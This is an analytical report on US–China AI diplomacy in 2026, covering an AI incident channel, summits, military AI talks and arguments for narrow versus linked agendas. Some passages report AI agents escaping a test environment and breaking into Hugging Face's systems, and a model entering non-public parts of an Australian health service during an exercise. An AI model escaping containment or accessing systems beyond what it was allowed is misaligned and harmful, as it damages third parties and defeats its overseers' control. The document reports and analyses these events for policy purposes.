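On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. The new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the new rules covered such rentals. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

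The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm, hour-long meeting. The leaders also had tariffs, farm exports and the war with Iran to discuss, and they would probably have met whatever the AI agenda looked like, so Greer's separation of chips from AI safety may not explain why the meeting went ahead. The episode does show that the American government could tighten the controls without either leader calling off the talks, at least while both wanted good relations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with agricultural trade, and he counted AI itself, along with chip controls, among the contentious issues.

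China's account of the AI discussion was general. Xinhua, in a report carried by Global Times, said Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He then told NBC that both leaders favoured guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they hadn't gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece, *Τραμπ*).

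The most important item came only from the American side. A day later, on 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Global Times' account of Xi's remarks on human control does not mention weapons.

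In the same interview, Bessent also described the scope of the unwritten promise in two ways, first as "any military decisions" that AI makes and then as only major military operations. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for the crew would break a rule about any military decision, but a rule about major operations would probably allow it. This ambiguity leaves commanders with little guidance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

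It could also have been written down in other documents or at other meetings that week. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on the same day. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI or even repeat the Lima sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

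American and Chinese officers were meeting too. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), they discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and the safety of ships and aircraft in Shanghai during the week of the summit. The maritime talks, which had stopped between August 2022 and April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*), deal with encounters at sea and in the air. The published lists of subjects do not include AI. The memorandum on preventing military crises remained unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (3 December 2026) attributed the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

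This division of labour leaves a gap. Suppose an AI-guided drone misreads a manoeuvre and rams a warship. That would be an AI incident, a maritime accident and possibly the start of a military crisis. As far as outsiders can tell, the two governments haven't decided which channel to use for the first call.

### What is unpublished about the incident channel

By early December, neither government had published the working rules of the AI incident channel. VOA noted that Bessent did not say in his speech whether the channel was operating. The governments may have settled more in private, but three practical matters remain unclear to outsiders.

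One is the threshold for an alert. Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a government's "SI models", without defining "serious". An event mentioned by EconoTimes shows how difficult the definition could be. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual records. If the model had entered a Chinese government service instead, American officials might have thought the incident too minor for an alert, while Chinese officials might have called it an intrusion by an American system into a state network.

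The same event raises a problem that a definition would not solve. The model belonged to a company, and the American government can pass on a warning only after the company informs it. No published information about the channel covers whether a company must inform its own government, or how quickly.

It is also unknown who would staff the channel. It probably needs both diplomats and engineers, because a diplomat who can deliver a message at any hour may be unable to judge whether its explanation is technically plausible, and an engineer who can judge that might have no authority to tell the armed forces that an apparent attack was an accident. Both would have to know in advance whom to reach on the other side.

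After an alert, the recipient might want to warn its own companies, ask for technical records or cut off a network, and the sender might regard any of these as an abuse of its openness. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both a common understanding of how to respond and shared criteria for when to call.

There are reasons to keep some of these rules secret. For example, an attacker who knew the exact threshold could try to stay below it. But that concern hardly applies to the name of the office that answers the call, and if states published a few basic facts, AI companies would know where to send their own reports.

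### The AI summits

The United States and China also take part in larger forums, where the agenda has changed considerably since 2023. The British government held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and limited its agenda to the safety of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm.

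Each later host widened the subject. At Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety, and sixteen companies made safety commitments. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI *Action* Summit and gave much of the programme to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. India's AI *Impact* Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was mainly about development and access, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes.

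The change made sense for many of the governments that attended. A country with no frontier developer has limited influence over how companies test their models, but it has a direct interest in whether its citizens can use them. However, the change left less attention for the dangers the series was created to address. It also did not guarantee agreement, because governments disagree about inclusion and regulation too. China signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, although both had signed the much more alarming text at Bletchley.

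### The UN bodies and the military track

The General Assembly resolution that set up the Global Dialogue also created a forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but does not recommend particular policies. Like the Dialogue, it covers only non-military uses. The United States still voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, because it objected to a UN role in governing AI, and excluding military uses did not address that objection.

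Since 2023, governments have discussed military AI in a separate series of meetings called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first meeting, in The Hague, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, participants considered a more specific text calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

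China did not endorse the Seoul document, yet two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a very similar sentence about nuclear weapons. The Seoul text contained much else, so the nuclear passage may not have been the obstacle. It's also possible that the forum mattered more than the subject, and that China preferred to make such a promise directly to the United States, as an equal, rather than join some sixty governments in endorsing a document that others had drafted.

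The United States has also become less interested in multilateral talks on military AI, as its absence from the UN's informal exchanges in June 2026 suggests. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, the two strongest military powers in AI now prefer to deal with the subject between themselves without writing anything down.

### The network of institutes

Governments' own testing bodies formed the most technical of these forums. After the Bletchley summit, several countries set up AI safety institutes to evaluate advanced models. In November 2024, the institutes and similar offices of nine countries and the European Union launched an international network in San Francisco to work on testing methods, risk assessment and the detection of AI-generated content. The founding members included the United States but not China.

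In December 2025 the members of the international network of AI safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had also dropped the word earlier that year, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name suits the US government, which distrusts talk of AI safety, and it also fairly describes much of the institutes' existing joint work. The narrower remit seems to have helped keep the United States in the network.

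The network's main subject is close to the first item in Bessent's programme, the testing of advanced models. American specialists could therefore discuss test methods with British, Japanese and Singaporean colleagues in the network and with Chinese colleagues in the US–China dialogue. Members of the network are used to cooperating on technical work, unlike participants in the dialogue, but the dialogue includes China, the rival whose models most worry the American government.

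Public accounts of the forums show the subjects divided as follows.

| Forum | American and Chinese participation | Subjects included | Subjects excluded or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Both | Risks and benefits; alerts about incidents; in the American account, testing before release and human control | Chip export controls excluded, according to Greer; global rules absent from the American account; military AI in no written outcome |
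| US–China military talks (November 2026) | Both | Crisis communication, encounters at sea and in the air | AI absent |
| AI summits, Bletchley to New Delhi (2023–2026) | Both signed at Bletchley; China signed in Paris and the United States did not | At first the safety of frontier AI; later also innovation, jobs, development and access | Chip export controls absent |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel (created 2025) | Both are UN members; the United States voted against the panel's membership | Safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models; scientific assessment of risks and opportunities | Military AI excluded |
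| REAIM (since 2023) | Both endorsed the 2023 text; neither signed in 2026 | Responsible military use, human control | Civilian AI outside its remit |
| Network of AI institutes (since 2024) | United States a member; China outside | Testing and measurement of advanced models, risk assessment | Chip export controls and military AI absent |

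## The case for starting with narrow technical subjects

The United States and China expected to begin their AI talks with how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. This was a modest aim for two governments that also disagree about chips, copying and weapons. But a modest start has serious defenders, who think rivals should begin with a few technical subjects on which all of them gain, and deal with their quarrels later or somewhere else.

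The case for starting with narrow technical subjects needs four premises to hold: some subjects benefit every party, specialists can handle them, early success builds trust, and the participants can settle their disputes in other channels. For instance, the benefit to both countries does little good if specialists can't keep politics out of the subject.

### Functionalism

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist, set out an influential early version of this view in *A Working Peace System*, a pamphlet published in London in 1943. Many British intellectuals were then planning regional or world federations, in which countries would hand some of their political powers to a common government. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, explains that Mitrany wanted to start from practical economic and social needs instead, and to keep ideology out. In this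 approach, called *functionalism*, countries cooperate on particular jobs they all need done. One of Mitrany's models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that managed dams and electricity along a river system crossing several states. The valley's needs determined what the agency did, so state borders mattered less. Mitrany hoped that such international cooperation would eventually "make frontiers meaningless". The pamphlet gave few practical details, but it later influenced the founding of some of the UN's social and economic agencies.

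Mitrany also expected governments to learn from business, and in 1943 he became political adviser to the multinational company Unilever. Rosenboim describes a process in which public bodies first reform themselves by adopting cooperative practices from private companies, then regulate those companies. The order has been similar in AI so far. Six companies were exchanging information under a written agreement in 2025, more than a year before the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for incidents. There is little sign, however, that the governments were copying the companies.

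A river authority loses nothing when its neighbour learns to control floods, but an AI developer can lose a good deal by explaining how it makes a model safe, because the same knowledge may help a rival build a better model. Anyone who applies functionalism to AI therefore has to check whether a technical subject is part of the competition.

### Finding subjects that benefit everyone

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a meeting in Singapore that May. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use the phrase *areas of mutual interest* for research and information-sharing that competitors can do together at little risk to themselves. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete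 for orders but collaborate on aviation safety. AI developers also share an interest in safety, because a highly publicised accident in one country could make people everywhere reluctant to use AI, including the products of developers who had done nothing wrong.

Their first example from AI is the *risk threshold*, a level of danger at which a developer must act, perhaps by adding safeguards or delaying a release. A model that could substantially help people planning cyberattacks might cross such a threshold. Developers can compare thresholds without revealing how they built their models. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since a company with a strict threshold may lose customers to one with a lax one.

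Bengio and colleagues extend the phrase to certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, and they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. But they mostly apply it to subjects they have already judged suitable, and their report doesn't explain how to decide whether a new subject qualifies. For the underlying analysis they cite Bucknall and colleagues, who do have a method for deciding this.

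Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks that a state takes when it cooperates with a rival on safety research:

- *The work may advance dangerous AI everywhere.* Some safety techniques also make models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- *The work may help the rival catch up.* This matters most to a state that believes it is ahead.
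- *The work may expose secrets about something other than AI.* To estimate what an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- *The work may give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm*, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries will use.

They then rate four areas of research against each risk.

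| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms (ways to confirm claims about AI systems or hardware) | Minimal: they confirm claims and mostly don't improve the system | Minimal: partners can restrict checks to properties that both already know | Minimal to moderate: hardware checks may require sensitive details | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a way to fake compliance |
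| Protocols (written procedures and best practices) | Minimal: they record existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what both know | Minimal: partners can leave out national security matters | Minimal: nobody handles a partner's systems, though states sometimes push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure (shared computing power and software) | Minimal to moderate: general tools are useful for other research too | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use them, but its partners might notice | Moderate: new systems may reveal details of the national ones they build on | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or insert a backdoor |
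| Evaluations (tests of models' abilities and safety) | Minimal to moderate: the effect is small beside direct work on capabilities | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn how to draw out a model's full abilities | Moderate: tests for weapons or hacking skills use specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a rival access to a model |

Protocols have the lowest rating on every risk, and verification mechanisms come second overall. The differences are small. No rating is higher than moderate, and evaluations score only half a step worse than verification on three risks and the same on the fourth. The ratings are also the researchers' judgements, supported by reasons but not by measurements. Bucknall and colleagues say that their results are no reason to avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations.

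Protocols do well partly because they are *less* technical than the other areas. Governments can agree on the outcome a company should achieve and leave their engineers to reach it separately. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that drafting a protocol can become more political than doing research, and that the politics may damage the science.

### A favoured and a disfavoured subject

Suppose that the United States and China wanted to check how much computing power a developer had used to train a model. This is a form of verification, a favoured area. The risk of advancing AI capabilities is low, because a method for measuring computing power probably wouldn't make a model more capable. Some other kinds of verification carry more of this risk, because checking a system's properties mathematically can reveal abilities that its developer didn't know about. The risk of disclosing too much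 is also low if the two governments agree beforehand exactly what the method will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty sets such limits by allowing surveillance aircraft to carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

The remaining two risks are harder to avoid. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips will also see its security systems, and designing a device that reports on a chip's activity may require detailed knowledge of the chip. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposed devices that would work with any chip. The other risk is that a country helping to design the method hides a flaw in it so that it can cheat later. The partners could publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make cheating harder without ruling it out. Checking computing power therefore passes the test, but only with several precautions.

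Suppose the two countries wanted to test together whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This evaluation would not directly improve the ability it measures, but the second risk still applies. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling earlier language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A state that wanted a dangerous ability could also use a reliable score for it to track its progress.

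The third risk is the most serious here, because a good test of this kind draws on expert knowledge of biological weapons, which neither government wants to give the other. The fourth risk depends on how closely the two countries work together. Two teams that write test questions have few opportunities for sabotage. A team with access to the other country's model has more, although its hosts would probably notice.

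The same test gives a different result for other evaluations. A joint study of how often models produce false or biased statements would reveal no weapons knowledge, and neither would research into why test results are unreliable. An earlier list of subjects for unofficial talks, *Topics for Track IIs* by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), went further and suggested sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade human oversight. People who draw up an agenda probably have to judge each proposed activity separately, since a heading such as "evaluations" covers both harmless and dangerous work.

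### Giving the work to specialists

The Frontier Model Forum makes the organisational case for a narrow scope. Its May 2026 brief warns that members of an exchange with a vague mandate may send one another so much loosely relevant material that nobody can find the important parts. They may also fail to warn the people who most need to know, because no one has the job of receiving that kind of warning.

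If members agree on a short, fixed list of subjects, each company knows which team to send. A team that attends to share jailbreaks, for example, can use what it hears to improve its safeguards, so it has a reason to keep attending. A fixed list probably also helps the companies' lawyers, who can settle in advance what an engineer may tell a competitor without giving away intellectual property or breaking competition law.

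The Forum has never tried a broad agenda, so nobody knows whether one would have worked worse. Its explanation is still plausible, and the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, show what can happen when participants haven't agreed on a subject. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks made little progress.

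With a narrow agenda, both governments would have known whom to send. But China might have stayed away, because the controls were the subject its delegation cared about and leaving them out would have suited the country that had imposed them.

Even when the subject is agreed, specialists can do only part of the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government yet has an arrangement that combines skill in testing models with national security authority and diplomatic coordination. An engineer may therefore reach a sensible agreement with a Chinese counterpart but be unable to commit anyone to it.

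Technical language can also hide a political disagreement. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, notes that Xi Jinping has called for AI that is "secure and controllable". The phrase could mean that AI should protect its users, or that a country should develop its own technology and guard it against foreigners. Specialists who put such a phrase in a shared standard might find later that their governments had agreed to different things.

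### Trust, and disputes left to others

Supporters of a narrow start expect people who have solved an easy problem together to find the next one easier. Political scientists call the spread of cooperation from one subject to another *spillover*. Unofficial talks between experts of rival countries, known as *Track II dialogues*, can also prepare the way for other talks. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together on AI since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published by Tech Policy Press, credits these meetings with helping to lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva. The experts kept meeting after the official talks stopped, and a 2026 Brookings report described a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors.

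This is encouraging, but the Brookings–Tsinghua talks were about AI in national security, which is not a safe technical subject. The subject was probably manageable because the participants spoke for themselves and could not bind their governments. The talks are therefore better evidence for starting unofficially than for starting with an easy subject.

Kimmel points out that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels, and thinks those discussions should stay there. Kimmel expects that the two countries will never agree on censorship, and advises the United States to develop its own countermeasures rather than negotiate over it.

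The main alternative is issue linkage, such as relaxing export controls in exchange for safety commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment calls "chips for safety". Such a deal might give China a reason to accept rules it would otherwise refuse. But safety work would then depend on the chip negotiations, and a dispute over one shipment could stop engineers from discussing how to contain a runaway program.

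### A poll of thirteen experts

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Kimmel published a poll of 13 people on which subjects an official US–China dialogue should take up. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six had experience of Track II dialogues or AI safety work.

Each respondent rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. *Feasibility* was the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the subject, given the many ways US–China dialogues have failed. *Value* was the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took the subjects partly from an earlier study of promising topics and partly from press coverage of the announced dialogue.

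Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these subjects would be valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50% feasible: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and saw the subjects as more urgent.

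Four subjects led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the danger that current or near-future models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Weapons, biosecurity and non-state actors are good subjects for a narrow start because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align on them. Kimmel proposes that a working group begin with these subjects by exchanging information that either side would lose little by sharing, then move gradually to closer cooperation.

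Nuclear risk is an exception, since few subjects are more political, yet it was one of only two that the former officials thought had a better than even chance. They may have remembered that Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on it at Lima. If so, a precedent can make a subject feasible even when it is not technical, and negotiators who look only for technical subjects may overlook one on which their governments have already agreed.

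Thirteen people are too few to establish a precise ranking. If one of the seven officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points, which could easily change the order of two subjects with similar scores. Kimmel found the respondents through professional connections and referrals, so they don't represent all former officials or all AI safety experts. Former American officials also cannot tell us with any confidence what the Chinese government would accept.

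The difference between the groups is more informative because it appeared on nearly every subject. People who had negotiated with China for the US government expected less from a new dialogue than people who had worked on AI safety or met Chinese experts unofficially. Either group could be wrong. The negotiators may be judging an AI dialogue by the failures of older ones, and the others may never have had to get two governments to approve a text.

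The poll also seems to conflict with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who consider tests for biological and chemical weapons a comparatively risky area for cooperation. Much of this conflict disappears if governments do what Kimmel recommends, which is to tell each other which incidents and risks they have observed and what they learned about managing them. They could do this without exchanging the tests or the expert knowledge of weapons that goes into them.

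### Whether the safest subjects are worth the trouble

The main objection to choosing subjects this way is that rivals may end up cooperating where they need it least. Bucknall and colleagues estimate the risks of cooperation but leave its specific benefits to later research, so a subject can do well in their analysis and offer very little, and this could happen often. Protocols are safe largely because they record what both countries already know, but a country gains most from learning what its rival may have good reasons to keep secret.

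Suppose a country would gain 2 and lose 1 by cooperating on one subject, and gain 8 and lose 4 by cooperating on another. A government that compares only the losses will choose the first and come out 1 ahead. If it also weighed the gains, it would choose the second and come out 4 ahead.

Bengio and colleagues partly support the objection, even though they aim to promote research. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt best practices. On child sexual abuse material, they consider the science comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main difficulties. If they are right, competitors who meet only to improve their methods will miss a large part of the problem.

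The objection is weaker against common standards. Two countries may each have a sensible definition of an AI incident, but they can't usefully compare their records if the definitions differ. Agreeing on one definition benefits both without requiring either to reveal a secret.

It is also weaker against verification, where the tools are immature and could be badly needed. In 2015, China and the United States promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on each government's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge. A limit on computing power would be easier to check if the tools existed. However, verification research is useful mainly when governments have an agreement to verify, and to negotiate one they would have to discuss subjects that a narrow agenda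 postpones.

Defenders of a narrow start also reply that a working channel is valuable in itself, whatever its first subject. Officials who meet regularly about test methods learn who their counterparts are, what they mean by their terms and which of them can answer a technical question quickly, all of which they would need to know in an emergency. If the Asia Society is right about the two bureaucracies, they also need practice, which is safest on a subject where a mistake does little damage.

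The evidence is thin, and observers disagree about it. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing a later agreement, whereas the Carnegie Endowment says the talks failed to deliver meaningful progress. That agreement is presumably the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Asia Financial thought that decisions to use nuclear weapons had probably not come up in Geneva, but Tech Policy Press describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, and Kimmel writes that the two governments discussed nuclear command and control in 2024. The Geneva talks may therefore have led to the agreement. Official talks then stopped for two years.

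Semafor found in May 2026 that even people who saw value in a channel were wary of trusting China, while others thought dialogue could backfire. The disagreement did not follow party lines. Kimmel, who favours talks, accepts that both governments may want to hold them without acting, perhaps to look responsible or to delay binding rules. In that case, regular meetings could give a false impression of progress.

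A channel also has to work when someone needs it. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, US Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two countries' crisis line. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Regular technical meetings might have given the Americans other people to call, but those people would probably have needed permission to answer.

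## The case for putting incidents and disputes on the agenda

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. A forum limited to comparing test methods would have had little to say about it. The incident strengthened the case for a broader agenda, which rests on two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that a safety forum must discuss the events and threats that endanger its members. The second is that rivals who negotiate over several subjects together can reach bargains they could never reach on one alone.

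These arguments lead to different agendas. Runaway agents belong on the first even if nobody has anything to trade for progress on them. Chip export controls belong on the second because China wants them relaxed, whether or not the controls make anyone safer.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* put the number of agents at 700.

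The incident affected customers as well as the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users, as a precaution, to replace the access tokens that let programs into their accounts. OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers were helping it establish what the models had done inside both companies' networks and how they had affected other third parties.

The timing supports the first argument. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), the agents got out of their test environment between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI reportedly didn't know until it saw Hugging Face's announcement. The two companies began official contact around 20 July. For several days, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but didn't know by whom, and OpenAI, which could have identified the agents, was apparently unaware of the attack.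 Requiring OpenAI to report incidents would not have helped at that stage. A standing channel might have, because Hugging Face could have used it to ask every major developer at once whether the agents were theirs.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reported that he later called for a legal duty to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents. Other companies proposed SAFE, the exchange for incidents and near misses, within weeks.

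Existing law may not have required a report of the breach. LawAI, a research institute, reviewed the four kinds of incident that California's frontier AI law makes reportable and concluded that three did not apply. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer to get around its controls, and LawAI doubted that the breach met every condition. If reporting requirements can exclude an event this serious, companies that want to learn from such events need another place to discuss them.

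Governments' concerns broadened too. In May they had worried mainly about criminals and terrorists. By September Bessent was listing "uncontrollable agents" alongside non-state actors among the dangers the two countries should agree on, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He said that responsibility for the Hugging Face incident lay with OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". In China, the cyberspace regulator warned on 1 September about frontier models escaping controlled environments, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Other accidents came to light that summer, so the Hugging Face incident was probably not the only cause of this shift, but an agenda that dealt only with malicious outsiders had plainly become too narrow.

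### AI weapons and attacks on infrastructure

If agenda items are chosen by how dangerous they are, military AI is hard to leave out. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ask what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship hit another's. They want working-level experts to settle what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and then to extend the talks to conventional weapons.

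They also claim that military AI is the most tractable subject. They argue that both governments want to avoid an unintended war, whereas American and Chinese companies compete directly for customers, and distrust over COVID-19 and surveillance complicates talks about misuse. This reverses the usual advice to begin with civilian technology. They have a point about interests, but common interests have not produced agreements quickly. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, although hardly anyone disagreed with its content.

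Stokes and Remler expect American critics to complain that talks encourage concessions to China and that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly. They answer the first complaint by arguing that diplomats can use talks to deliver warnings. They answer the second by arguing that the United States already has a published policy on military AI, so its negotiators could promote that policy rather than accept new limits. These arguments may reassure Americans, but they give China little reason to attend.

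In September, two participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue made more specific proposals, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and protecting energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments couldn't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

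The hotline is meant for cases in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. A call could establish that the first action was an accident, or at least that the country responsible was still investigating. Comparing test methods would reduce the chance of such an accident but would not help officials deal with one.

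Imran Khalid makes a similar case for infrastructure in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). Khalid wants the two governments to agree on which civilian systems are off limits and what each side should do when an autonomous system acts without orders. He argues that the United States cannot credibly ask China to give up offensive AI while preparing its own for use. Rules of conduct would require less, since each country could keep its capabilities and promise only not to aim them at targets such as hospitals.

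Some advocates of discussing these subjects would still postpone some of them. Zhao recommends starting with incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by outsiders, and perhaps discussing nuclear command, infrastructure and other military uses later. These advocates therefore disagree with supporters of a narrow agenda mostly about timing and how soon the dangers could materialize.

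### Distillation

The US government has pressed hardest on distillation. On 8 September, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that the two governments could take up distillation and AI weapons at later meetings, once they had built some trust.

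The first argument is weaker for distillation than for runaway agents. A copied model may lack safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress, but the United States and China disagree about whether the copying happened and whether it is dangerous. Khalid considers distillation the subject most likely to poison the talks and doubts the best-known charge, a White House official's statement that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by copying Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 fifteen days later. Engineers pointed out that this was hardly enough time to collect Fable's answers, train a very large model on them and release it. The timing doesn't rule out copying by the other five firms or in Moonshot's earlier work.

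Khalid also suspects that American negotiators want to use the charge as leverage over market access and data. If so, distillation is on the agenda as something to bargain with, and the case for including it rests on the second argument.

### How linking subjects can produce an agreement

In "Negotiation Arithmetic" (1983), the American negotiation scholar James Sebenius showed that negotiators can change the outcome by adding or removing subjects and parties, though they often treat the list of subjects as fixed. If two parties value the subjects differently, each can concede on those that matter little to it in exchange for gains on those that matter more.

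Suppose the United States could relax its chip controls, and China could let inspectors verify how much computing power its developers use to train models. The numbers below are invented. Each is a government's own estimate of how much better or worse off it would be than with no agreement.

| Agreement | United States | China |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chip access alone | −3 | +6 |
| Verification alone | +7 | −4 |
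| Both together | +4 | +2 |

The United States would reject an agreement on chips alone because it would lose 3 points. China would reject one on verification alone because it would lose 4. Forums that dealt with the two subjects separately would therefore fail on both, however skilled the negotiators were. Together, the subjects leave the United States 4 points better off and China 2, so both have a reason to sign. The package works as long as each government's own column adds up to more than zero, so nobody has to compare American points with Chinese ones.

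Adding subjects can also destroy an agreement, as Sebenius warned. Suppose the United States insists on adding a promise to stop distillation, worth 2 to the United States and −3 to China. The American total rises to 6, but China's falls to −1, so China refuses the whole package, including the two parts on which the governments could have agreed. A stronger party can also use linkage to threaten harm on one subject unless the other side gives way on another. The weaker party may then sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than it was before the threat.

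### Chips for verification

Neither government has publicly offered this trade, a version of what the Carnegie Endowment calls "chips for safety". In September, US Trade Representative Greer kept controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) described these controls as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

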